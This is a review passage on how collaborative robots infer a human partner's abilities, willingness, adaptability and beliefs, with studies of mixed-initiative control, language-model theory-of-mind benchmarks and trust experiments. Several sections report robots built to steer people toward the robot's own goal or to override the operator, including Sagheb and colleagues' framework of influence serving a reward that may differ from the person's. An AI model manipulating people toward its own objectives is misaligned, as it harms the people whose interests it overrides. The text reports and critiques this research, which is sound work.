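A success rate for casings is little help with a job the robot has never seen the worker do. Tisnikar and colleagues address this in ad hoc teamwork, where an agent has to work with a partner it doesn't know and has had no chance to plan with. Their method estimates a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as whether the partner can pick things up in the kitchen or put them down in the bedroom. After each task, it does the following:

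1. It draws 500 candidate lists of abilities at random.
2. For each candidate, a planner works out how the two would have done the task together if the partner had exactly those abilities.
3. It compares each predicted course of events with what happened and keeps the candidates that come close enough.
4. For each ability, it computes the share of the kept candidates that include it. If 40 candidates remain and ten of them include "can put things down in the bedroom", the probability of that ability is 25 percent.
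5. It treats abilities above 50 percent as present and plans the next task accordingly.

The estimate carries over to new tasks because none of the abilities is specific to one task. If the partner avoided the bedroom while returning a blanket, the robot can allow for that when a later task involves a bowl in the bedroom. The robot also keeps the candidates from earlier tasks, so the evidence accumulates.

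Tisnikar and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the robot and its partner both know the goal, and that the partner knows what each of them can do. The partner can also correct the robot when its next action doesn't fit. These assumptions rule out ignorance and competing goals as explanations for the partner's behavior, so the method only has to distinguish inability from strategy. A robot in a workshop would have to deal with those other explanations first.

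The live partners in the tests were computer programs. In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the method correctly judged almost all of them after five tasks. It outperformed an "optimistic" robot that assumed its partner could do everything and a "pessimistic" one that assumed its partner had only the abilities it had seen. With a partner that could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom, the share of the robot's actions that needed correcting fell from about 75 percent to below 5 percent. With a more capable partner, it fell to below 30 percent.

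In a simulated kitchen, the method judged which of ten abilities a partner had, and after five tasks it was still wrong about 18 to 20 percent of them. The robot assigned its partner fewer actions the partner couldn't do than the optimistic robot did, including in new recipes and layouts. But for two of the three kinds of partner, the number of corrections hardly fell. There were many equally good ways to make a salad, and the robot couldn't tell from the partner's abilities which one the partner would choose.

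People are even less predictable. Fifteen participants each played 15 rounds of the kitchen game with an assistant that did not adapt, and the researchers later ran the method on the 225 recordings. It often learned nothing, because few of the planner's predictions resembled what people had done. An extended version compares each recording with up to 50 different plans per candidate and accepts the candidate if any of them fits. The share of abilities that each version got wrong was:

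| What the game prevented the player from doing | One plan per candidate | Several plans per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Handling vegetables | 49% | 29% |
| Cutting or delivering | 75% | 39% |
| Handling plates or delivering | 46% | 27% |

The extended version is clearly better, but it wasn't compared with a robot that assumes its partner can do everything. Players who couldn't handle the three vegetables lacked three of the ten abilities, as did players who couldn't use the two plates or deliver, so that robot would have been wrong about 30 percent of the abilities in both cases. The extended method's error rates of 29 and 27 percent are hardly better. The players' limits were also set by the game's rules, whereas a person with a sore shoulder may manage a lift in the morning but not in the afternoon. A yes-or-no list can't express that, although in simulation the method did adjust when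 a partner's abilities changed between tasks.

### Able but unwilling

A person can be perfectly able to do a job and still refuse. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built a household robot that estimates willingness and takes ability for granted. To decide who should do a step, it compares its own expected time, including time lost to failures, with the cost of asking:

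cost of asking = *w* × *t* / *p*

Here *t* is how long the step would take the person, *w* is how many times as much a second of the person's time is worth as a second of the robot's, and *p* is the probability that the person will agree, which a language model estimates from the conversation so far. Suppose a step would take the person 20 seconds and the robot 60, and *w* is 2. If the person is 80 percent likely to agree, asking counts as 50 seconds of the robot's time (2 × 20 / 0.8), so the robot should ask. If the chance of agreement is 40 percent, asking counts as 100 seconds, and the robot should do the step itself.

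The robot can't do some steps, so it has to negotiate. When one participant wanted it to cut open a package, the robot explained that it couldn't and offered to fetch the scissors. The participant agreed to do the cutting.

Eighteen people worked with the robot on three tasks, such as assembling a toy car. Together they completed 78 percent of the tasks, compared with 28 percent with a robot that let a language model divide the work. Much of the difference comes from the robot's estimate of its own skills, which the comparison robot lacked, so it kept assigning itself steps it couldn't do. People also did 40 percent of the steps with the full system and 18 percent with the comparison robot. Negotiation raised the share of the robot's requests that people accepted from 55 to 86 percent. Yu and colleagues tested the willingness estimate separately in simulation, where removing it gave a worse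 balance between success and human effort.

### When both the worker and the robot make mistakes

Yu and colleagues assume that a person who agrees to a step will do it correctly. In a smoke-filled building, both the operator and the robot may misjudge the ground ahead, so each should sometimes overrule the other. Researchers call this mixed-initiative control. Natarajan, Xue and Gombolay studied it in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality* (2023), using a game modelled on urban search and rescue. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues followed with a larger evaluation in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024).

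The player steers a robot across a frozen lake, an eight-by-eight grid with holes, slippery patches and fog. Slipping means falling into a hole and starting again. The player identifies slippery squares correctly 90 percent of the time in clear air but only 40 percent in fog, while the robot is right 75 percent of the time in both.

Whether the robot or the player should give way depends on whether they are in fog or clear air. Suppose half of the doubtful squares are slippery, the robot and the player make mistakes independently, and the player thinks a square is safe but the robot has marked it as slippery. In fog, the chance that the square is slippery is 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4), or 82 percent, so the robot should intervene. In clear air, the chance is 0.75 × 0.1 / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9), or 25 percent, so the robot should yield.

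The player can override even a correct intervention, so the robot also estimates how likely the player is to comply, using the same beta distribution as for success rates. If a player has accepted three of four interventions, the estimate is again 67 percent. Before each move, the robot simulates many ways the game could continue, drawing the player's responses from this estimate, and picks the action with the best average score. It can let the player's move stand, block it, or replace it with its own, and it can explain why it stepped in.

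In the first study, 29 players tried five versions of a robot that followed a fixed rule for when to step in. They scored highest when the robot took control and lowest when it never intervened. But most players' least favourite version took control without explanation. Their favourite blocked a move and explained why, although explanations did not significantly improve scores.

The 2023 paper tested the adaptive robot on only six people. In the 2024 evaluation, 25 new players tried the adaptive robot, the fixed rule, and a version designed to work against them. Scores were significantly higher with the adaptive robot. It was also the favorite of 68 percent of players, while 20 percent preferred the fixed rule and the rest didn't answer.

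The adaptive robot both modelled the player and planned further ahead than the fixed rule, so the evaluation can't separate the effects of these two advantages. In simulations, a version that planned the same way without a model of the player did worse, especially with unskilled players, which suggests that the model helped. But that comparison used simulated players, and the real players were students who played two rounds with each robot.

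Natarajan and colleagues had the robot learn only a player's compliance, not their skill, which can mislead it. A player who rejects the robot's advice in clear air is probably right, but the robot would take the rejection as a sign that the player is generally uncooperative. It might then withhold advice later in the fog, where the player needs help. To avoid this, the robot would have to keep separate estimates for fog and clear air.

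### Adaptability as a hidden variable

Sometimes the robot knows a better way to do the whole task and has to judge whether the worker will go along with it. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, studied this with a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. They have to turn the table one way or the other first. If they turn it so that the robot faces the door, its sensors can detect the exit and the team is less likely to hit something. The person doesn't know this and may prefer the other direction. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

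The bounded-memory adaptation model represents a person's adaptability as *α*, the probability that they switch to the robot's way of doing a task, rather than keep to their own, when they notice that the two differ. "Bounded memory" means that the person bases this choice only on the last few steps, because people rarely have time to consider everything that has happened.

The robot can't observe *α*, so it starts with five equally likely values and updates them by Bayes' rule. If the model's small allowance for random actions is left out, the probabilities change like this:

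| Adaptability | At the start | She insists once | She insists twice | She switches the first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 13% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 10% | 3% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

A POMDP planner uses these probabilities to decide whether to keep pushing. The robot accepts a short stand-off with an adaptable partner to get the better route, but gives way to a stubborn one because the table would otherwise never move.

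A robot's judgement of a person's adaptability depends partly on how many past steps it assumes the person remembers. In a pilot with 30 people, the researchers assumed that people remember only the previous step. In 23 percent of cases, the person and the robot got stuck like pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Both gave way at the same moment, and then the person went back to their original direction. The robot had just switched to that direction, so it took the person for adaptable and started pushing again. With an assumed memory of three steps, the robot could recognise that the person had returned to their own plan.

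The main experiment used an online simulation in which 69 people chose rotations by clicking buttons. The instructions made the worse direction look closer, and the researchers kept only participants who preferred that direction. With the adaptive robot, 57 percent switched to the better direction, compared with 26 percent with a robot that had swapped roles with them to learn their preference. A third robot never gave way, so everyone had to switch, but people found it less trustworthy than the adaptive one, and one person called it "stubborn". Some people who adapted invented reasons for the robot's behaviour, such as a lack of room to turn the other way.

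### When the robot could simply ignore the person

A robot turning a table with a person can't ignore its partner, because neither can turn the table alone. But when a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, the robot can ignore them, because only the arm moves anything. A robot rewarded only for the task would ignore the joystick whenever the person's input conflicted with its plan. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) therefore adds a penalty for every step on which the robot appears to pursue a different goal from the person's.

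The better goal earned 11 points, the worse one 10, and each step of disagreement lost 0.32. If the person switches with probability *α* at each step, a disagreement lasts 1/*α* steps on average. Ignoring the option of giving up midway, insisting is worthwhile when the average penalty, 0.32/*α*, is less than the one point at stake, that is, when *α* is above 0.32. A robot whose initial estimate of *α* averages 0.5 would therefore insist at first and give way after the person has insisted once. The actual planner may insist for more or fewer steps, depending on how far the arm has to travel and how clearly its movements reveal the robot's goal.

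In the experiment, 51 people each used the arm three times to clear two bottles from a table. They first said which bottle they wanted to take, and the researchers made the other one the robot's preferred goal. Of the 16 people with the adaptive robot, 12 went for the robot's bottle at least once, and nine did so on the last attempt. When the robot followed the person's lead, 15 of 17 people stuck with their own choice every time. A robot that always went for its own bottle scored the most points, but people trusted it less than the adaptive one.

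The "better" bottle was better only because the researchers gave it an extra point. The experiment shows that a robot can change what people choose without losing much of their trust, but it doesn't show that people gained anything from the change.

### People learn what the robot can do

In these models, a person either adopts the robot's whole plan or doesn't. But people often change just one thing because they have learned something about the robot. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) describes a person and a robot working at a table with cups, bottles and bins. The robot doesn't know where one bin is and could knock another off the table, and it can't lift the far bottle while it is full of water. The person can move a bin and empty the bottle, but has no reason to do so before seeing the robot fail.

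The score for a round is the number of objects that end up in the bins:

| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | Also moves a bin | Also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the near bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

After seeing the robot try something, the person learns the best response to that action with probability 0.9. The robot has to choose between a good score now and a failure that teaches the person something useful. If there are three rounds, these are the expected totals:

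| Robot's plan | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Try both bottles every time | 0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56 |
| Take the near bottle every time | 1 + 2.8 + 2.98 = 6.78 |
| Do nothing | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Near bottle first, then both twice | 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6 |

The best plan begins with a guaranteed failure. A robot that assumes people learn everything at once would choose the last plan, because it would expect them to work out from the falling bin that they should also empty the bottle. It would predict a total of 8.56 but do worse than if it had stayed idle.

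Sixty people played three rounds with a real robot arm. When the robot had to infer from people's actions what they had learned, the policy that allowed for partial learning scored 42 percent more than the one that assumed complete learning. The difference was 52 percent when the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next and told the robot. Under the complete-learning policy, six of ten people did not empty the bottle in the second round, as the partial-learning model predicts. People learned a little more slowly than either model assumed. After one failure, 73 percent of those who had seen the robot try both bottles knew what to do, compared with the 90 percent expected, and everyone knew by the third round.

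Asking people also makes planning much easier. Otherwise, the robot has to track, for each of its actions, whether the person has not seen it, may have learned from it, or has certainly learned from it. Ten actions give 59,049 combinations. Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that a robot that knows what the person has learned should stop experimenting as soon as the person has learned to respond to one of the actions in its best plan, and repeat that action until the end.

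No group had a robot that explained its limits beforehand. Saying "I can't lift a full bottle" takes a few seconds and could have saved the first round. Letting people learn from the robot's failure makes more sense when the robot can't explain the problem or people wouldn't believe the explanation.

### When should the robot steer the worker?

The table-carrying robot also knew something its partner didn't: it couldn't see the door from the other side. Pushing was a slow way to communicate this. If a worker still prefers her own direction after hearing the reason, she may know something the robot doesn't. Perhaps turning the table the robot's way hurts her wrist. The robot would rate her adaptability as low and give way, which is the right response but based on a mistaken judgment of her. If she reluctantly went along instead, the robot would record a success even if her wrist hurt.

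The robot should allow for the chance that its own goal is worse than its coworker's. Suppose it is right with probability *q*, and choosing the better goal gains one point while choosing the worse one loses one. Steering the coworker toward the robot's goal then gains 2*q* − 1 points on average. If a single step of disagreement carries a penalty of 0.32, the robot should be at least 66 percent sure before it tries, even if the coworker would give way at once. In the studies, the robot was told which goal was better, so it did not have to estimate *q*.

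A robot that influences people may also not serve their interests. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, define influence as a change in a person's behaviour that increases the robot's reward, which may differ from the person's. In one example, a self-driving car merges by nudging into another driver's lane. The driver slows down the first few times, but may later speed up to keep the car out.

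They observed this kind of change with 11 people who interacted with a drone and 20 who drove a simulated car, over more than 25 interactions. Existing methods of influence worked at first but became less effective as people learned to avoid or ignore the robot. A robot that also predicted how its behaviour would change people's future strategy kept its influence better. The adaptability models treat *α* as fixed for the whole task, so they would miss such a change, for example if a factory worker who gave way to the robot in every disagreement on Monday had become much less adaptable by Friday.

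People can also become more willing. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind participants who used a navigation robot repeatedly. One participant at first refused to let the robot ask other people to move, because doing this independently was part of their identity. The robot left the choice open, and the participant later let it ask in noisy places, where they found it did this better, but not everywhere. If the robot had recorded the first refusal as low adaptability, it would have stopped offering, and if it had pushed, it would have overridden something the participant cared about.

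## Can language models do the mental-state reasoning?

The robots described so far depended on a designer to write down what a worker might want, how she would act on each goal, or which rules she followed. A language model could do some of this work. It is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a piece of writing, and it has picked up a lot of everyday knowledge about what people do and why. A vision-language model also accepts images.

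Robots differ in how much they leave to the model:

- **A step after the inference.** Kolb and colleagues' household robot uses a language model only to pick out which mistaken beliefs matter. They chose a small model that can run on local hardware, partly for privacy.
- **The likelihoods.** The designer still lists the possible goals, but the model estimates how well the worker's actions fit each one.
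- **The hypotheses as well.** The model also suggests what the worker might want or believe.
- **The whole inference.** The robot describes the scene in words and asks the model where the worker will look for the bracket.

### Asking directly or updating beliefs explicitly

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, compared the last two options. Their system answers a question about someone's mental state as follows:

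1. The language model extracts from a written description what happened and what the person did and said.
2. It proposes a small set of hidden variables, such as what the person saw and what they believe.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable, and the system drops the unlikely ones.
4. It estimates the separate probabilities that Bayes' rule needs, and the system combines them by ordinary arithmetic.
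5. If the answer is still too uncertain, the system adds a variable or includes an earlier event, and tries again.

To decide whether an extra variable is worthwhile, the system gives each version a score:

score = −(uncertainty of the answer) − *α* × (number of hidden variables)

In one example, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The system must judge whether she believes they are fresh. It first models only what she saw and what she believes, which gives a probability of 50 percent. The uncertainty is then ln 2, or 0.693, and a penalty of 0.04 for the two hidden variables brings the score to −0.733. The system then adds her goal and considers her action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use damaged roses, so her action is evidence that she believes they are fresh. If this raised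 the probability to, say, 95 percent, the score would improve to about −0.26, and the system would keep the larger model.

Across five sets of test questions, the language model GPT-4o answered 63 percent correctly when asked directly and 81 percent when it worked inside this system. The gain was largest on long descriptions of people moving around a house, where accuracy rose from 44 to 75.5 percent. Having researchers specify the variables by hand raised the average by only about two more points. According to *Who Knows What* (2026), two earlier systems of this kind, BIP-ALM and LIMP, assume that goals and beliefs are about where objects are in a home.

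GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might gain less from the extra structure. The system also inherits some of GPT-4o's errors. It sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses, and its probabilities can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

### Building with someone whose goal is hidden

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (August 2026), Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues made a language model part of the belief update on a real robot arm. A person and the robot take turns placing nine blocks on a small grid. Each partner has a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side and can't see the other's picture. The structure has to match both.

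The robot's software has five modules:

1. **Mental-state inference.** For each picture the person might have, a language model predicts what the person would do, and then rates how well the predictions fit the person's actual moves.
2. **Planning.** A language model chooses the next subgoal, then a block and a position for it.
3. **Checking.** An ordinary program makes sure that the block is available, fits in the grid, overlaps nothing and has support underneath.
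4. **Replanning.** If a move fails the check, a language model revises it using the reason for the failure.
5. **Conversation.** A language model turns the person's speech into suggestions that the planner can use, and writes the robot's replies.

The ratings from the first module replace the likelihoods in the goal-inference formula. The robot starts by giving each of four possible pictures a probability of 25 percent, and it updates these probabilities after every second step. People needed 5.2 steps on average, so the robot made only two updates per task. The average probability of the correct picture rose after both updates.

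With only two updates, the robot would end up 57 percent sure of the right picture if each update favoured it over every other by two to one. For the robot to reach 90 percent, each update would have to favour the right picture by more than five to one.

The researchers first paired simulated players. Each pairing played ten games of at most 15 steps. Some players used the language-model planner, and others used a policy from reinforcement learning, which they had learned by trial and error while practising with each other.

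| Pairing | Games completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two reinforcement-learning players | 100% | 5 |
| Two language-model players | 60% | 12 |
| One of each | 0% | 15 |

The reinforcement-learning players were excellent partners for each other and useless to a stranger. The same thing happened in a pilot with five graduate students, who each worked with three versions of the robot:

| Robot | Students who finished | Average steps | Trust score afterwards |
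|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with mental-state inference | 5 of 5 | 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Language model without it | 5 of 5 | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 of 5 | 10.2 | 57.1 |

Four students, all working with the reinforcement-learning robot, gave up in frustration after eight to fourteen steps. The robot's average of 10.2 steps therefore comes mostly from unfinished games. The average trust score before the experiment was 68.6.

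Some students quitting is evidence against that learned policy, but it shows little about mental-state inference, because everyone also finished with the language-model robot that did no such inference. The fair comparison is between the first two rows. With inference, the task took 1.2 fewer steps and trust was 3.8 points higher, which is encouraging but could easily be chance with five people.

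### Waiting until a false belief gets in the way

The block-building robot took turns with its partner, but a robot in a home has to decide when to act. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, June 2026) tests this in simulated homes. The robot watches events as they happen and should do nothing until a person needs help. In one example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot doesn't intervene while his mistake has no effect on what he is doing. When he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and gives it to him.

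The test has two kinds of task. In one, the robot must correct a false belief, as with David's apple. In the other, it must work out an unstated goal, for example from someone's repeated failure to do something, and complete the missing step. Some of the people in the scenarios are children or use wheelchairs.

This rule makes the robot wait longer than Favier and colleagues' planner, which deals with a false belief as soon as it would change the person's next action. Waiting avoids remarks about beliefs that never matter, but it can waste more time than it saves. With the workshop's timings, if the robot had waited until the worker opened the wrong bin, she would have been spared a three-second warning but lost 20 seconds.

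The researchers connected several vision-language models directly to the simulator and compared them with their own system, MindClaw:

| System | Acted in time when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 0% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The most common error was doing nothing. OneThinker never acted, so it got a perfect score for staying silent. The test's combined measure averages the first two columns, so a robot that never acts would score 50 percent. On this measure, GPT-5.4 scored 55 percent and MindClaw scored 68 percent.

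MindClaw keeps a table of where things are and where each person believes those things are, much like the belief records described earlier. After each observation, a "trigger" chooses whether to update the table, reason about the person, generate an action, or stop. It follows rules that the researchers extracted from successful and failed practice runs, and it uses a language model when no rule clearly applies. The system completed no tasks without the table and 3 percent without the rules. Without the rules, the trigger did nothing in 61 percent of the cases where it should have recorded a person's belief, so the later steps lacked that information.

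The size of the language model mattered much less. The trigger chose the right operation 89.7 percent of the time with GPT-5.5 and 88.8 percent with Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model. Excluding cases where it chose to do nothing, the figures were 64 and 61 percent. MindClaw had the advantage of practice on this kind of task, but it still failed about six tasks in seven.

### Answering questions and acting on the answers

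A model may correctly answer a question about what a partner knows, then fail to use that answer when it acts. Researchers call answering such questions literal theory of mind and acting on the answers functional theory of mind. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) measured both on the same 300 tasks.

Teams of mostly two or three AI agents work in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only its partner can reach that cabinet. When the task ends, the agents also answer questions about what the others know. Before accepting a task, the researchers checked that agents could complete it when they shared all private information, so that failures would not simply reflect poor navigation or handling of objects.

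These are the average scores of the four models with complete results:

| Model | Questions, standard tasks | Actions, standard tasks | Questions, hard tasks | Actions, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 27.5% | 39.2% | 63.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini-Flash | 27.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| o3 | 34.2% | 12.5% | 52.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 44.2% | 3.3% |

On the hard tasks, every model was far better at answering questions than at acting. None of the seven models, including three with incomplete runs, completed a hard task in all three attempts. The researchers examined 40 failures and traced 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent knew the right cabinet but told its partners only after they had put the object in the wrong one and used up their messages.

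On the standard tasks, however, both Gemini models completed more tasks than they answered questions about correctly, and GPT-5.4 scored the same on both measures. The gap on the hard tasks comes partly from how the researchers made them. A program wrote new tasks from examples, and for the hard set, 90 percent of those examples were tasks that GPT-5.4, Sonnet and DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed, compared with 80 percent for the standard set. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3.2 were also among the seven models tested. The zeros therefore show that reproducible failures are easy to find, but they do not measure how often a robot would fail in an ordinary house. Newer models may also do better.

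Other work points to the same weakness. *ToMAS* (2026) cites results in which models correctly answered over 80 percent of questions about a shared task, but under 40 percent of those that required modelling what a partner knew. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) had one agent use speech, movement, gaze and facial expression to guide or mislead another about which of two boxes held a reward. Instructing small vision-language models to consider the other agent's beliefs did not reliably change what they did. A system with a separate theory-of-mind module succeeded in every condition.

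Language models can still be useful partners. In May 2026, Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, reported on a two-dimensional computer game in which two players recolour boxes to match a pattern. One has an axe and the other a pickaxe, and they need materials from both. The researchers first had copies of the same model play together, with a limit of 30 minutes:

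| Model | Success rate | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 97.9% | 504 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 96.3% | 510 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.0% | 1,395 |

They also used language models to label signs of collaboration in the game logs, such as considering what the partner could do. Qwen3-Coder planned around its partner and asked for clarification more often than the others, but it tended to forget its tools and finished least often. MiniMax-M2 showed far fewer of these signs and often duplicated its partner's work, yet it nearly always finished. How much a model talks about its partner's situation is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will perform.

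Twenty-seven people then played with GLM-4.6. They mostly rated it well and liked that it explained its plans and took the initiative, although some had to give it detailed instructions. The study had no comparison agent and no significance tests, so it doesn't show whether considering the partner made the agent more helpful.

### The "illusion" result and what came after it

In 2024, there was reason to doubt that language models could do any of this. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked whether a robot could use a model as a stand-in for a human observer. In one of their 20 situations, a robot has to take a block to a place on its left or one on its right. It picks up the block and steps left. The question is whether someone watching could tell where it is going.

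GPT-4's answers were close to those of 100 people who judged the same situations. Then the researchers changed the questions in three ways:

- They added irrelevant information, such as a label on the robot that reads "Not a Legible Agent" but that the observer can't read. GPT-4's accuracy fell for every type of behaviour.
- They added that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 got one of the 20 situations right.
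- They asked the same question ten times. GPT-4 kept switching between yes and no.

The researchers concluded that language models' apparent ability to reason about mental states was an illusion. Their second result is the strongest. The third is weaker because the answers they highlight came from the setting that makes the model's output most random. People also made mistakes. Of the 20 who watched a video with the robot blurred out, 75 percent correctly chose "can't say".

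The result was part of a wider dispute. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kosinski found GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds, while Ullman showed that small changes to the tasks made GPT-3.5 fail. It also describes later work that traced many of these errors to a poor grasp of the physical situation rather than a failure to represent beliefs.

Newer models handle such changes much better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote 14 new questions based on Ullman's alterations and gave them to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Claude got full marks on ten questions with reasoning switched on and on four with it off. In one question, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered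 that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

Almost every model still failed four questions, which covered two of the alterations. In one of them, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. The flower is in plain view, so Adu would see it when he or she returned, but Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. A robot with the belief records described earlier would get this right.

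De Haan and colleagues used stories, so their results do not show how a current model would do on Verma and colleagues' robot situations. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described language models as matching people on theory-of-mind tests but brittle when the questions change slightly.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment in which two small models held separate internal representations of what a character believed and what was true, and altering these changed the models' answers. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found components that respond when a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same components respond to an out-of-date photograph, which involves nobody's mind. These results suggest that the models do more than repeat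 memorised stories, though at least part of their method is not specific to beliefs.

### Response time

A correct inference doesn't help if the robot makes it after the worker has opened the wrong bin. Mangalindan and colleagues chose a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, to keep delays short, but their main results are in steps, not seconds. Some of Shaji and colleagues' participants praised the agent's speed, while others wanted it to respond faster. MindClaw reduces computation by calling a model only when it needs one. It processed about 4,500 tokens (pieces of words) per episode, half as many as GPT-5.4 did when connected directly.

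Another remedy is to divide the work between two models. In *DPMT* (2025), a large model works out the partner's intentions in the background, while a smaller, faster one chooses the next action using the latest estimate. While the worker is still in the storeroom, the workshop robot could likewise work out what she has missed, so that it would only have to look up the answer when she came back.

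The system in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) is similarly divided. Adding a theory-of-mind module significantly improved its work with people, but in some cases it did better without the module. The researchers suspect that the language models were not good enough at inferring mental states. If so, the fast part was acting on wrong estimates of its partner.

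## Do people work better with such a robot, and do they accept it?

A robot can correctly work out that its coworker is about to look in the wrong place and still be no help to her, for example because she doesn't believe it. Studies with people measure up to four outcomes, and researchers often run them together when they summarise their results:

- task performance, such as time, errors or points
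- understanding, meaning whether people can follow what the robot is doing and predict what it will do next, which researchers call transparency
- trust, which researchers measure by asking people or by watching whether they follow the robot's advice
- impressions, such as how intelligent, competent or warm the robot seems

A robot can do well on performance and badly on acceptance, or the reverse. In the tests of adaptability, the robot that scored the most points was not the one people trusted most. Viewers of the 2011 patrol videos reported only their impressions, so their answers don't show whether people work better with such a robot.

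### Telling people what has changed

Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, focused on understanding. In their online study, 110 people tidied a virtual room with a simulated robot, which had to put away a teddy bear and a ball. While fog hid the room, the researchers swapped the toys. The robot then asked each person whether to start on the left or the right, so someone who wanted the ball put away first sent the robot to where the ball used to be.

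Each person worked with one of four robots, which considered the person's beliefs, desires, both, or neither. The robot that considered both went where the person sent it, reported that someone had swapped the toys, and asked whether to take the toy there or go to the other one. The robot that considered only beliefs reported the swap but did not ask what the person wanted. The robot that considered only desires followed the person's choice and never mentioned the swap.

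Afterwards, people rated how well they had understood what the robot was doing, how well they could predict it, and how closely its behavior matched their expectations. Each of the two robots that mentioned the swap scored significantly higher on these questions combined than either of the two that didn't. Also asking what the person wanted made no significant further difference.

The evidence for fewer misunderstandings is that people rated the two robots that mentioned the swap higher for helping them understand what had changed. No one asked people afterwards where the toys were, which would have tested their understanding directly. A robot could also have reported the swap by announcing every change it came across, without tracking what the person believed. The study therefore shows that people benefit from hearing about a change, but not that the robot needs a model of their beliefs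 to tell them.

The most considerate robot seemed more competent than the two that did not mention the swap, but the four robots did not differ significantly in how warm they seemed or how uncomfortable they made people. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people did not place the most trust in the robot they understood best. The only significant difference in trust was between the beliefs-only robot and the one that ignored both beliefs and desires. This result is uncertain because four robots make six pairs, and each extra comparison raises the chance of a false positive. After a standard correction, the difference in moral trust (whether the robot seemed sincere, for example) would remain significant, but the difference in trust in the robot's performance would not.

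### When people reject the correction

In the virtual room, believing the robot cost people nothing. Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Handle The Truth?*, made people choose between the robot's word and their own memory. They had 98 people work in person with a Pepper robot:

1. The participant drew a slip of paper showing three colours in a certain order, which the robot had to find out.
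2. The participant watched as the experimenter put a red, a green and a blue ball into three boxes.
3. While the participant filled in a questionnaire outside the room, the experimenter swapped two of the balls.
4. The participant came back and asked for the balls in order, and Pepper pointed to a box each time.

When a participant insisted on the wrong box, Pepper either explained that they were mistaken or went along with them, depending on the group. Of the 50 people in the group that Pepper corrected, only eight accepted the correction.

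The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the robot or in how warm, competent or discomforting they found it. They also gave similar answers about whether it had considered their initial belief, helped them understand the change and followed their instructions. With about 50 people in each group, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.57 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

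Pepper could find the right order only if the person accepted its correction, so correcting people helped about one in six. Many of the others were suspicious of the robot. Some said they trusted the experimenter more, which is understandable because they had just watched the experimenter fill the boxes. Several wanted to know what had happened to the balls. Hellou and colleagues suggest that Pepper could say it saw the experimenter swap the balls while the participant was filling in the questionnaire. That explanation would give people a reason to doubt their memory, which a correction alone does not.

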